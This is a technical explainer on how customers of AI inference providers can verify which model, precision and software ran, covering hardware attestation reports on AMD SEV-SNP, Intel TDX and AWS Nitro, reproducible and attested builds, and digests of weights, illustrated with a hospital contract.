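# Proving What an AI System Ran: Hardware Attestation Reports, Reproducible Builds, and Digests of Weights and Software

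## What has to be proved, and which evidence covers which part

Most people use large language models through a provider, whose computers receive requests over the internet, run the model and send back text. Those computers hold the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn a request into an answer. One reason people rely on providers is the hardware needed to run a model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K2, says the model's 8-bit version with a long context window needs at least 16 data-centre GPUs. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure to explain why so many organisations rent. The customer sees the answer but not the machine that produced it. Three techniques from computer security can supply part of the missing information: hardware attestation reports, which the processor signs to describe the software it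 started; reproducible builds, which other people can repeat to link a program to its source code; and digests, which identify the exact bytes of a file.

Suppose a hospital pays a provider to summarise patient notes with a named open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The model has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 GB at full precision (here bf16, a format that uses 16 bits per number). The hospital tested the model at that precision before letting clinicians rely on the summaries, and the contract specifies both the model and the precision. The hospital now wants proof that the provider ran that model at that precision.

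Wu and colleagues at Tencent write a provider's promise as *C* = (*m*, *v*, *q*, φ, *E*), where *m* is the model family, *v* the checkpoint or version, *q* the numerical precision, φ the decoding and serving settings, and *E* the behaviour of the interface, such as the format of tool calls. A provider can break any of these five parts of the promise without changing the model name on the response, because the provider also writes that name.

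### What can differ unseen

Precision is the property most likely to differ from what was promised, because lowering it saves the provider money. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. The hospital's model shrinks from 140 GB to 70 GB at 8 bits and to 35 GB at 4 bits, so the provider needs fewer GPUs for each copy, but the customer gets lower quality. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 commercial endpoints for the same model, gpt-oss-120B. The six that providers market as 8-bit or "Turbo" scored on average 5.5 points below the thirteen bf16 endpoints on one set of mathematics problems and 9 points below on a harder set. A quick general-knowledge test showed no gap. Those six endpoints were labeled, but a provider could omit the label and cause the same loss without telling customers.

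A provider can also swap the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an audit of three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that promise access to well-known models, in which 45.83% of the fingerprint tests failed to confirm the model's identity. A hospital's contractor is presumably less risky than a grey-market reseller, so the figure shows that substitution happens, but not how often a hospital should expect it.

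The settings and the software can also vary. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists a shortened context window, a cheaper hidden prompt, a smaller reasoning budget, skipped layers, and a cached answer to another user's similar question. Much of the variation is innocent. *DiFR* (2025) compared public hosts of the small model Llama 3.1 8B with a bf16 reference and found that some diverged from it much more than others. It warns that a gap can come from heavy quantization or just from a different tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads). Moonshot AI thought the problem serious enough to release a public test of other companies' hosting along with Kimi K2.6, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls releasing the weights only half the job.

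Reading a system's answers will not establish which model produced them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit copies. The classifiers scored between 48.7% and 51.7%, where chance is 50%. Earlier researchers had used the same set-up to tell different model families apart about 98% of the time, so the method can detect a switch to another family but misses a switch to an 8-bit copy. Wu and colleagues point out that a determined provider can also recognise test questions, send those to the genuine model and send everything else to a substitute.

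### The basic concepts

A digest is a short fingerprint of data. A hash function such as SHA-256 takes an input of any length, whether 140 GB of weights or a one-line note, and returns a 32-byte digest. Changing one bit of the input changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. Two people who compute the same digest therefore hold the same file. A digest is "just an identifier", as *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) puts it, and does not show whether the file is any good.

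A signer makes a digital signature with a private key, which they keep, and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. If the provider signs a note that reads "we ran the model you paid for", the hospital can show the note to a court but learns nothing about the machine, because the provider is the party it doubts.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Even the operating system cannot access its memory, and the hardware disables debugging tools inside it, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). This isolation matters to the hospital because the provider administers the computer, and on an ordinary server an administrator can make any program print any digest. In cloud data centres, a TEE usually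 holds a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

When a TEE starts, the hardware computes a digest, called the measurement, of the code and data it loads. Software loaded later does not change the measurement, and this limit causes most of the difficulty in attesting model weights.

An attestation report contains the measurement and is signed with a key in the hardware. The software inside the TEE can also fill in a field called the report data, for instance with a nonce, a random number that the hospital has just chosen so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reduces verification to three checks: the signature leads back to the chip manufacturer's certificates, the measurement matches a value the reader trusts,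 and the nonce is fresh. A report that passes is evidence that a genuine TEE started with the approved software.

A measurement is useful only if the hospital has a reference value to compare it with. If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and settings always produce a bit-for-bit identical program, the hospital can build the program and compute the reference value itself. If only the finished program is public, the hospital can still compute the value from that. If the software is closed, the hospital has to accept the vendor's value, and then it learns only that, in Imamura's words, "something with this digest is running inside the TEE".

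### Who does what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gave these jobs common names. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, released it in 2023 as RFC 9334. Its formal status is "informational", though people often call it the standard for remote attestation. It defines a vocabulary and leaves the protocols to others. In one of its examples, a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a machine that is not known to be in a good state.

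In the hospital's case, the attester is the provider's machine, which produces the evidence. The endorser is the chip manufacturer, whose certificate confirms that the signing key belongs to real hardware. The verifier is the program or party that compares the evidence with the reference values and issues a result. The relying party is the hospital, which uses that result to decide whether to send the notes. RFC 9334 also defines a reference value provider, usually the software's maker.

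One organisation may fill several roles, and the hospital should check which ones the provider fills. The document describes two arrangements. Under the "passport" model, the provider's machine obtains a result from a verifier and shows it to the hospital. Under the "background-check" model, the hospital receives the raw evidence and passes it to a verifier, which the hospital can also run itself. All of these are legitimate. But if the provider both picks the verifier and supplies the reference values, the chip manufacturer's signature is the only thing in the chain that does not come from the provider, and that signature covers a number whose meaning the provider has explained. Imamura's design is based on this concern and treats the supplier of the reference values as potentially dishonest.

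### Five claims

One way to define what the hospital bought is by behaviour, as *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does. If *M*\* is the contracted model and *S* is whatever the provider runs, the service has integrity when *D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε for every request *x* and the bill follows the published prices. Here *D* measures the distance between the two distributions of answers. The definition is sound, but a customer cannot test it for every request, and the provider sees each test arrive. Digests and attestation instead identify the files and the machine, from which correct behaviour should follow. This identification breaks into five claims, each closer than the one before to what the hospital wants to know.

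1. Existence: these bytes exist.
2. Origin: this program came from this source.
3. Launch: this program started on genuine hardware.
4. Loading: the program loaded these weights.
5. Answer: this answer came from them.

The existence and origin claims are about files, so they can be true even when every machine in the provider's data centre is switched off. The launch claim is about one machine at one moment. The loading claim is about what happened on that machine afterwards, and the answer claim is about a single request, such as one for a patient's summary.

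| Evidence | Claim it reaches alone | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of weights or software | Existence, once the hospital has hashed the file itself | Whether any machine used the file |
| Provider's signed statement | None; it fixes who promised what | Whether the promise is true |
| Reproducible build | Origin | Whether the provider runs the program |
| Attested build (a TEE runs the build and signs a record of it) | Origin, if the build machine's hardware is sound | Whether the provider runs the program |
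| Attestation report | Launch | What the measured program does, which weights it loaded, what it answered |

Nothing in the table reaches loading or the answer by itself. Those two need a combination. (Recomputing an answer on a second machine tests it from the other end, and gives no information about the provider's hardware.)

### From a file to a running machine

If the provider sends the hospital the correct 32-byte digest of the 140 GB of weights, that is no evidence that a machine used them. The model is public, so anyone can compute the digest, and the provider could have copied it from a web page without ever downloading the model. The digest is useful for specifying exactly which weights the two agreed on, because an 8-bit copy has different bytes and so a different digest.

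A reproducible build also doesn't prove what the provider is running. If the hospital's engineers compile the published source code of the provider's inference server (the program that runs the model) and get a bit-for-bit copy of the program the provider published, they know that the published program matches its source code. But the provider could be running a modified copy that uses a cheaper model.

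An attestation report links the build to the machine, but engineers need the build to interpret the report. They compute the measurement that their own build should produce and compare it with the one in the report. If the two match, the machine started with code built from the source they read. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". If there is no source to check, the report identifies a program that no outsider has read. A measurement identifies known-good code only when somebody has audited the source and can rebuild the code from it.

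That evidence covers what was launched, but not the weights, which a server normally reads from disk after the TEE has started and the measurement has been taken. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference inside TEEs, describes putting the expected weights digest, and the code that enforces it, into the part that the hardware does measure. In a variant that Imamura sketches, the server computes the digest of the weights it has loaded and adds it to the attestation evidence. Either way, the hospital reasons that the hardware signed this measurement, that the measurement matches this program, and that the program rejects or truthfully reports any other weights. The conclusion depends on the hospital having read the program correctly, because the hardware doesn't measure the weights directly.

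The weights digest can match even when the model runs at a different precision from the one in the file. For example, an inference engine can read the genuine bf16 file and convert it to 8 bits in memory. Only the settings would show this change, so the measured software has to include them.

The answer claim also needs evidence linking the output to the program and input that produced it. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary attestation certifies the software on a device but doesn't guarantee what the device computes next. It builds on a stronger form, proof of execution, in which the signed evidence covers the verifier's challenge, the program, its input and its output together. The prototype runs on a microcontroller, so its low overhead is little guide to the overhead for a 140 GB model, but the same structure can be used. *Trusted Model Environment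 for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies a similar structure to a language model, with separate attestations for the weights and the private inputs, and a third that binds both to the output.

Without that tie, the provider could keep one machine with the right program and weights for attestation and send the patient notes to a cheaper one. The existence, origin, launch and loading claims would all be true, but the hospital's summaries would not come from the attested machine.

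In exchange, the hospital has to trust the chip vendor. Song, who prefers a purely mathematical proof, objects that a TEE moves trust to the vendor's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks. The trade is probably still good for most buyers, because the chip vendor has no stake in the contract. The hospital also can't collect any of this evidence without the provider's help, so it has to ask for the evidence before it signs. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies and found no cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider that customers could adopt without the provider's cooperation.

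## Identifying the software: runtime digests, reproducible builds and attested builds

The processor measures a program, that program checks the weights, and the hospital accepts the check because somebody has read the program. So the hospital needs an identifier that covers all the software on the provider's machine, and a way to trace that identifier to source code that a person can read.

### What a runtime digest has to cover

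An inference server in a confidential virtual machine is a stack of software, and a change at any level can alter the summaries or expose the patient notes.

| Layer | What a dishonest provider could do with it | How a digest can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, which boots the virtual machine | Load a kernel other than the approved one | The processor measures it at launch |
| Kernel and initial RAM disk | Read or change the memory of any program on the machine | The boot measurements include them |
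| Kernel command line (options passed at boot) | Switch off security features or start a different first program | The boot measurements include it |
| System files | Replace any system program or library | The command line contains their hash, and the kernel checks every block it reads |
| Container images, which hold the inference engine | Run a modified engine | A settings file lists their digests |
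| Settings | Lower the precision or shorten the context window | The command line contains the hash of the settings file |
| GPU driver and GPU firmware | Run the GPU without its protections | The system files include the driver, and the GPU signs a report of its own |

Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a commercial service that works roughly like this. Its settings file names the weights, the container images, the virtual machine image version and the machine's resources. The kernel command line includes the file's SHA-256 digest, and at boot the machine checks that the file on disk has that digest.

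The processor folds the parts it measures into a single value. As Arko and Asad explain in *Kettle* (2026), each step hashes the old value together with the digest of the next component:

*m*(new) = *H*(*m*(old) ‖ *H*(component))

Because nobody can reverse a hash, the final value depends on every component and on the order in which the machine loaded them. Suppose the provider changes the precision setting from bf16 to 8 bits. This changes the settings file's digest, which changes the command line, so the measurement no longer matches the one the hospital expects. But changing the precision after boot, for example through an administrator's interface, would not change the measurement, so the measured software has to refuse settings from anywhere other than that file.

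Designs differ in where they put the settings. Cocoon, a network that runs AI models in Intel TDX machines, puts the hash of the system files on the command line but supplies the runtime configuration separately (*TDX and Guest Images*). One image can then serve many deployments, but its hash does not cover the settings, so a customer has to find out what does. Writable disks raise a similar problem. Tinfoil lets customers attach encrypted disks and leaves them out of its measurement because they are meant to hold data and no code. That is fine as long as the software never runs a program from such a disk.

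A single combined digest is easy to compare, but the provider should also publish the digest of each layer. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a mismatch comes from a new kernel or a new precision setting. AMD SEV-SNP reports one launch measurement, while Intel TDX has five measurement registers, four of which software can extend after launch. On TDX, all the registers that cover software have to match.

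### Names, commits and measurements

The provider's documents will contain several kinds of identifier, and they are not interchangeable. The repository's owner can move a version name such as "v2.1" or a branch name such as "main" to different code. A git commit identifier is a digest of the source files and their history, so it fixes the code that the developers wrote. It also fixes the libraries that the build downloads, but only if the repository contains a lockfile, which lists each library's exact version and digest. Git computes the commit identifier with SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have produced collisions. Arko and Asad record the digest of the file tree as well, which makes an attack harder, and say that hashing every file with a newer function would fix this weakness.

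A container image digest identifies a finished package, while a measurement identifies what the processor loaded. The processor computes the measurement using the chip vendor's own procedure, so it differs from the SHA-256 digest of the image file even when both refer to the same software. Engineers need a tool from the vendor or the developer to match the two.

If the provider hands over a measurement but no source code, the hospital can only check whether the software has changed. If it tested the service in March and sees the same measurement in June, the machine started the same software both times, so the hospital would notice a quiet switch to a cheaper engine. But it can't tell whether the software did what the provider claimed in March. The measurement also changes when the provider patches a security hole, and the hospital can't distinguish that patch from a downgrade.

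The abstract of *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a 2024 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, says that reference values often come from a third party, with no way to audit their origin. Its subtitle calls remote attestation "worthless" without reproducible builds. That is too strong, since attestation can still detect change without them, but a customer can learn little from an unexplained number. Lilly (2026), writing from inside Meta in *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, likewise argues that a hash of the booted code is meaningful only if an outsider can reproduce the expected value. WhatsApp has had trouble reproducing its own images, and Lilly offers a bit-identical kernel as a proof of concept.

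### How to make a build reproducible

Compiling the same source twice often gives two different files. To make them identical, developers have to use the same build inputs each time and remove whatever varies during the build.

Developers fix a build's inputs by pinning them, which means naming each one by its digest so that the build stops if a download differs. The inputs include the source, every library, the compiler, the base system image and any closed files. Docker, the most common tool for packaging server software, does not pin inputs by itself. The usual command to install a package in a Docker build gets whatever version the package server offers that day. The resulting image has a digest, but the same recipe may never produce that image again.

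Variation during the build has a handful of well-known sources. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, take the following list from earlier work on ordinary software:

- Timestamps. The macro `__DATE__` in the C language writes the date of compilation into the program. Developers drop the macro or give the build a fixed date.
- Build paths. The macro `__FILE__` writes the path of the source file, so a build in one engineer's home directory differs from a build in another's. The compiler GCC has an option, `-ffile-prefix-map`, that replaces the path, or everybody can build in a directory of the same name.
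- File ordering. File systems list the files in a directory in different orders, and a build tool that processes them as they come gives different output. The build script has to sort them.
- Archive metadata. Archives record the owner and modification time of each file, which developers can set to constants.
- Compiler randomness. Some compilers invent random names for internal symbols. A fixed seed makes the names repeat.
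- Uninitialised memory. A tool written in C or C++ may write out memory that it never filled, and the leftover bytes end up in the program. This is a bug in the tool, and somebody has to fix it there.

A build that signs something is harder to reproduce. The usual signature algorithms need an unpredictable random number and may leak the private key without one, so two runs produce different signatures. Developers have to move the signing out of the build or treat the signed file as a pinned input.

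Building software with Nix, a package manager popular for this kind of work, does not guarantee the same output every time. Nix describes a build as a function of its inputs and identifies the source, libraries, compiler and recipe by digest, so every machine starts from the same environment. But Arko and Asad point out that a compiler or archive tool with any of the faults above will still produce different bytes inside an identical environment. A Nix identifier also doesn't show that the build machine followed the recipe. When a provider advertises builds that are "reproducible with Nix", the hospital should ask whether two people have run the build on separate machines and compared the output.

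Other tools produce whole machine images. Cocoon uses mkosi, an image builder, with packages from Debian, a Linux distribution that has worked on reproducibility for longer than most. Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, reports in *Building Trust Through Reproducibility* that it moved to the same combination. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Debian needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, and that the share of its packages that failed to reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. The remaining packages are presumably the difficult ones.

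Closed components limit what a rebuild can show. NVIDIA publishes source for the part of its GPU driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, but the libraries that programs call and the firmware on the GPU come already compiled. The provider can pin such a file by its digest and include it in the image, which will still reproduce bit for bit because the closed file is just another input. A successful rebuild shows that the image contains the same NVIDIA file that everyone else gets, but not what the file does, and nobody outside NVIDIA can compile it from source. The hospital already has to trust NVIDIA to make an honest GPU, so trusting its closed files as well probably adds little risk. The risk would be greater if the closed file were the provider's own inference engine.

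Finally, someone has to rebuild the image. A hospital is unlikely to compile a Linux image for every release, and it doesn't need to if a party it trusts does so and publishes the result. But if everyone assumes that someone else has rebuilt the image, it goes unchecked. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) reports a small test in which rebuilding an image and deriving its measurement took about 100 times as long as hashing its source. The gap should widen for larger software. Flashbots offers several levels of checking for users with different amounts of time.

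### How many deployments an outsider can rebuild

Wilde and colleagues tested this on real TEE software. They started from 232 applications on a public list of open-source projects for Intel SGX, an older TEE that isolates one program rather than a virtual machine, and 35 products in the online marketplaces of Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They kept software that runs in a TEE or contributes to what runs there, and dropped marketplace products that a customer can't buy directly. They also dropped inactive projects, meaning those that had not changed since January 2020, had been archived by their owners, or carried a warning against production use. This left 115 applications and products, 95 from the list and 21 from the marketplaces, with one in both.

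Checking software by rebuilding it requires source code with build instructions, and either a reference value to compare with the result or a released program from which to derive one. Of the 115 deployments, 88 lacked at least one of these two requirements: 59 had source but no reference value, seven had a reference value but no source, and 22 had neither.

The researchers tried to build the other 27 and asked the developers for help when a build failed or did not match. Twenty-five compiled, and ten of those gave the same measurement as the developer's release. Seven of the ten matched using public documents alone, and three matched only after the developers supplied unpublished information. For one of those three, Microsoft's CCF, a framework for confidential services, the missing information was the name of the directory in which Microsoft's servers run the build. The documentation for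 Gramine, which runs ordinary programs in SGX, named Ubuntu 22.04, but the developers had built the release on Debian 11 with particular packages and compiler options.

| Stage | Deployments |
|---|---|
| In the study | 115 |
| Lacking source or a reference value | 88 |
| Tested | 27 |
| Reproduced from public documents | 7 |
| Reproduced with the developers' help | 3 |
| Tested and not reproduced | 17 |

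Better documentation would not fix all 17 failures. Packaged versions of two common server programs, Nginx and MongoDB, create a new certificate during each build and include it in the measured code, so no two builds can match. Two other projects depend on components that are no longer available. In eleven cases the cause remains unknown because the developers never replied. The researchers examined two of these by hand. One, a payment system called MobileCoin, gave the same result regardless of the time, directory or file system, but that result did not match the published release. Because a measurement is a hash, a mismatch does not show which byte differs.

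Nobody could try to rebuild the 88, so they are not failed rebuilds. For the 59 with source but no reference value, a customer of a live service would be better placed than the researchers were, because the provider's attestation report supplies a measurement to compare with. The sample is also mostly SGX, with 95 deployments. Only 15 ran on AMD SEV-SNP and three on Intel TDX, the two technologies that matter for the hospital's large model. Four of the 15 on SEV-SNP were reproduced, all from public documents, compared with six of the 95 on SGX and none of the three on TDX. The differences between the technologies were not statistically significant, but with only 18 confidential virtual machines in the sample, that is weak evidence that the technology makes no difference.

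One of the TDX cases was a partial match. Secret Network, a blockchain platform, publishes an image for confidential virtual machines with instructions for checking it. On SEV-SNP, the rebuilt measurement matched. On TDX, the launch measurement and one of the four extendable registers matched, but the other three registers did not. The developers did not answer the researchers' question.

The choice of build tool mattered more. Among the 84 non-academic deployments, three of the seven that used tools with strict pinning (Nix, Bazel or Yocto) reproduced, as did two of the nine that used ready-made Docker images, two of the eleven with Docker recipes, and three of the 57 with no stated build system. The difference is statistically significant, but the tools may not explain all of it, because teams that care about reproducibility are also more likely to choose them.

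Interviews with 12 maintainers of SGX projects, half of them academics, suggest why so few projects make their builds reproducible. Only one maintainer called reproducibility a priority, and that team does not release a build that fails to reproduce. Eight gave it little or no priority. Seven took "reproducible" to mean that others can repeat a published result, and only three described getting the same program from the same source. The maintainer who prioritizes it said that customers think it important until they learn what checking involves, and then settle for a checkbox. Another thought that confidential virtual machines are so large that reproducing them is practically impossible, but the four successes on SEV-SNP contradict this.

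Only 12 of the 62 invitations got a response, so the proportions mean little, but the costs that respondents reported are more useful. One team gave an employee five to six weeks to make its build reproducible, and another spends 5% to 10% of its development budget on reproducibility. A company that sells confidential inference can afford this, so a customer such as the hospital could ask for the build instructions before it signs and have an engineer follow them on a machine that the provider doesn't control.

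### Attested builds

Some software is hard to build reproducibly, and some providers won't publish their source. With an attested build, verifiers don't need to rebuild the program. The provider compiles it once, inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a record of which source went in and which program came out. Verifiers then check the signature and compare a few digests.

Hugenroth and colleagues, at Cambridge and Linz, designed such a system and built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE. A build goes like this:

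1. The build service starts a fresh TEE from a public machine image, whose measurement anyone can look up.
2. A small program in the TEE, the Enclave Client, starts a sandbox, a compartment that keeps whatever runs in it away from the client.
3. The sandbox downloads the source and the build instructions and gives their commit hash to the client. The client accepts this hash once, before any of the project's own code runs.
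4. The project's build scripts run in the sandbox. From this point the design treats everything in the sandbox as hostile.
5. The sandbox reports the digest of the finished program. A false digest here achieves nothing, because users will compare it with the file they receive.
6. The client asks the hardware for an attestation document that covers the image's measurement, the commit hash and the program's digest.
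7. The service publishes the program with this document, adds an entry to a transparency log and destroys the TEE.

The build runs in a sandbox because it executes arbitrary code. Attestation covers only what the TEE started with, so a build script that took over the machine afterwards could replace the recorded commit hash with one from a harmless project, and the hardware would sign the false record.

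Existing projects typically needed fewer than ten lines of changes in a configuration file. The researchers compiled five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible, along with several other projects including the Linux kernel and the compiler Clang. Starting the TEE took about 42 seconds. The full set of builds took 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary server, 1 hour 34 minutes in the TEE (14% longer) and 2 hours 14 minutes with a stricter sandbox (62% longer, although the paper's introduction gives 68% as the upper limit). The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. It found no attack that would go undetected by a user who checks all the evidence, assuming the TEE itself is sound.

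Attested builds would have helped against the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds. Attackers broke into its build server and swapped a source file during compilation, so the repository stayed clean while customers received a backdoor. In an attested build, a tampered build image would have had a different measurement.

The hospital also needs to know the right measurement for the builder. If it relies on another attested build for this, it then needs the right measurement for that build's builder too. Hugenroth and colleagues propose to avoid this by making the first builder image reproducible, so that people can rebuild it, ideally from as little existing code as possible. Their prototype leaves this step for later. Its image is about 1.5 GB and includes the compilers.

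Kettle, a build system from the company Confidential.ai, lets a verifier check the builder. Its developers compile each release with StageX, a set of tools bootstrapped from source code, and assemble the builder's virtual machine image by a published recipe. A verifier rebuilds that image, checks that its measurement matches the published one and adds it to a list of accepted builders. The verifier then doesn't need to rebuild each program that this release compiles.

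In a Kettle build, the customer or developer sends a commit identifier and a nonce, and the host starts a fresh confidential virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. Kettle fetches the source and the libraries, rejects any that differ from the lockfile, runs the build and hashes the output. It writes a provenance document, a record of inputs and outputs in a standard format, and requests an attestation report. The report data has 64 bytes, of which the document's SHA-256 digest takes the first 32 and the nonce the rest. A verifier then makes three checks:

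- the report has a valid signature, an accepted builder measurement and the right nonce;
- the digest of the provenance document equals the one in the report data;
- the digest of the program equals the one in the provenance document.

Arko and Asad give no timings, but they note that Kettle has no inner sandbox yet. By the reasoning behind the Cambridge design, this is a serious omission when the provider is the suspect. A provider could submit a repository whose build script takes control of the virtual machine and requests a report for a document that falsely names the clean, audited commit. The builder's measurement would still be correct, because the machine did start as a genuine Kettle builder. Until the sandbox exists, the record protects well against a dishonest cloud operator but less well against a dishonest author of the code.

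Attested builds also work for source that the provider keeps secret. In Imamura's *Attestable Audit*, the builder publishes the digest of the private source, the digest of the build configuration and the measurement of the built program, all covered by one attestation report. The program itself goes only to the machines that will run it. The hospital learns that the measurement on its report came from source with a certain digest, but it still needs someone who has read that source to vouch for it. Kettle can also keep the source from the cloud company. The developer checks an attestation report from the empty builder, then sends the code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the builder.

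### What each method asks one to trust

| Method | Whom or what the hospital trusts | What checking takes |
|---|---|---|
| Digest from the provider alone | The provider | One comparison |
| Reproducible build | The hospital's own machine and tools, or whoever did the rebuild | Source, all inputs and a full rebuild of each release |
| Attested build | The chip vendor of the build machine, and the builder's code | One rebuild of the builder, then a signature and digests for each program |
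| Zero-knowledge compilation | The proof system and the code that implements it | The source and a mathematical proof |

The method in the last row requires neither rebuilding nor special hardware. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, ran a small C compiler inside a program that records every step and produces a proof that the compiler turned this source into this output. It worked on 200 random programs and 52 files from two cryptographic libraries, and the verifier rejected every attempt to swap the compiler, the source or the output. But for the random programs, the median compilation took 79 seconds, compared with 0.009 seconds for ordinary compilation. Checking a proof took about 50 seconds, so anyone with the source could recompile files this small thousands of times faster than they could check the proof. The compiler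 is a teaching project of about 10,000 lines that cannot handle much real-world C, so the method is a long way from building an inference server.

All three methods link a program to its source, but people still have to check the source and the compiler. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new copies of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. Two people who use the same malicious compiler will get the same backdoored program, bit for bit, and a TEE will attest to it. This is why StageX and similar projects build their compilers up from source.

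The hospital's choice depends partly on which hardware it already trusts. If the inference server runs on AMD SEV-SNP and the build ran there too, an attested build doesn't require trusting another chip vendor. If the build ran on Amazon's Nitro hardware, the hospital must also trust Amazon, as Imamura notes of mixed deployments in general. Hugenroth and colleagues also propose running the same reproducible build in TEEs from several vendors and comparing the results. A false program would then go undetected only if every vendor's hardware had failed, so the hospital could rely on the result without deciding which vendor to believe.

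An attested build's record depends on the security of the hardware that signed it. If attackers extract the signing key from one generation of chips, every record from that generation becomes suspect, and the provider has to withdraw those programs and build them again on newer machines. A reproducible build doesn't depend on such a key, and anyone who kept the source and the pinned inputs can repeat it years later.

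## Obtaining an attestation report from the processor and the GPU

The hospital learns which measurement the approved software should produce by rebuilding the provider's machine image or checking an attested build of it. It still has to find out which software the provider's machine started. The processor can report that, but most of a model's computation happens on a GPU, whose firmware the processor doesn't measure, so the evidence has to cover both chips.

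### From power-on to a signed report

The provider controls the hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines, so the hypervisor can't be the part that measures them. On AMD chips a small separate processor does the measuring, using AMD's own firmware. AMD's specification for SEV-SNP gives this order:

1. The hypervisor asks the firmware to begin a launch and passes it a policy, a set of switches that nobody can change while the machine exists. The firmware sets the digest to zero.
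2. The hypervisor hands over the machine's initial memory in pages. The firmware adds each page to the digest and then encrypts it with a key that the hypervisor can't read.
3. The hypervisor ends the launch. The firmware stores the final digest as the measurement, and only then can the machine run.
4. Software inside the running machine asks for a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own choice, the report data. The request passes through the hypervisor, but the machine encrypts and numbers its messages to the firmware. The hypervisor can block a request but can't alter or replay it unnoticed.
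5. The firmware fills in the report and signs it.

For each 4 KB of memory in step 2, the firmware computes

*d*(new) = SHA-384(*d*(old) ‖ SHA-384(contents) ‖ page type ‖ permissions ‖ address)

along with a length and a flag for migration. Because the address is part of the input, the provider can't load the right pages in the wrong places. The firmware treats a 2 MB page as a run of 4 KB pieces, so the hospital can compute the expected value without knowing which page size the hypervisor chose.

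The firmware leaves the contents of some pages out of the digest, including pages of the type "unmeasured" and pages that hold the hypervisor's description of the processor's features, which the firmware checks for unsafe values. It hashes zeros in place of these contents but still hashes each page's type and address, so the measurement would change if the provider added an unmeasured page.

The initial memory normally holds the boot firmware but not the whole operating system. To include the kernel in the same measurement, developers usually add the hashes of the kernel, initial RAM disk and command line to that memory, and the boot firmware rejects anything that doesn't match. Secret Network says its AMD measurement covers everything from the boot firmware to the file that lists the containers.

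According to Intel, the CPU measures a piece of software called the TDX module, which runs in its own processor mode beside the hypervisor. The module hashes the machine's initial memory into one register, MRTD. Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero, and software in the machine extends them as it boots. For these registers, enclaive's *Attestation Report* describes the same kind of chained hash as in AMD's launch digest. Software can extend these registers but can't reset them, so a malicious kernel can't erase the record that the boot firmware made of it.

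What each register records depends on the boot software. enclaive puts the kernel, the boot parameters and the initial RAM disk in RTMR1. Phala, which runs confidential machines for customers, puts only the kernel in RTMR1, the command line and RAM disk in RTMR2, and the application in RTMR3. The hash of the hospital's settings file is on the command line, so the hospital's engineers need the image developer's list of what each register holds to know which one to check. Secret Network lists firmware configuration and tables describing the virtual hardware among the contents of RTMR0, so giving the same image more memory or processor cores can change that register.

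QEMU's copy of the documentation for the open-source TDX boot firmware describes two configurations. One keeps the hypervisor among the trusted parts and makes measurement into the RTMRs optional, so it is no use to a hospital that distrusts the provider.

The hypervisor can also give a TDX machine more memory after launch, but it can't use the new pages to bring in unmeasured code. Under Intel's module specification, the machine has to accept each new page, and the module fills the page with zeros before the machine can use it.

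In Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the Nitro Hypervisor, which Amazon writes and runs, holds the measurements and issues the signed document, so there is no separate chip vendor. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six values, called platform configuration registers (PCRs). PCR0 covers the whole image file, PCR1 the kernel and boot files, and PCR2 the application. The build tool prints these three when a developer builds the image. PCR3 identifies the cloud account's role, PCR4 the server that started the enclave, and PCR8 the certificate that signed the image.

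### The fields to check

| What to check | AMD SEV-SNP report | Intel TDX quote | AWS Nitro Enclaves document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | One launch measurement | MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR3 | PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 |
| Platform version | Firmware version now, at launch, as reported and as committed | Measurement and version of the TDX module, and processor firmware version | No field |
| Debugging | Bit 19 of the policy must be 0 | The debug bit in the machine's attributes must be 0 | All PCRs are zero if debugging is on |
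| Data from inside the machine | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | A public key, user data and a nonce, up to 1,024 bytes each |
| Signature leads to | AMD's root certificate | Intel's root certificate | Amazon's root certificate |

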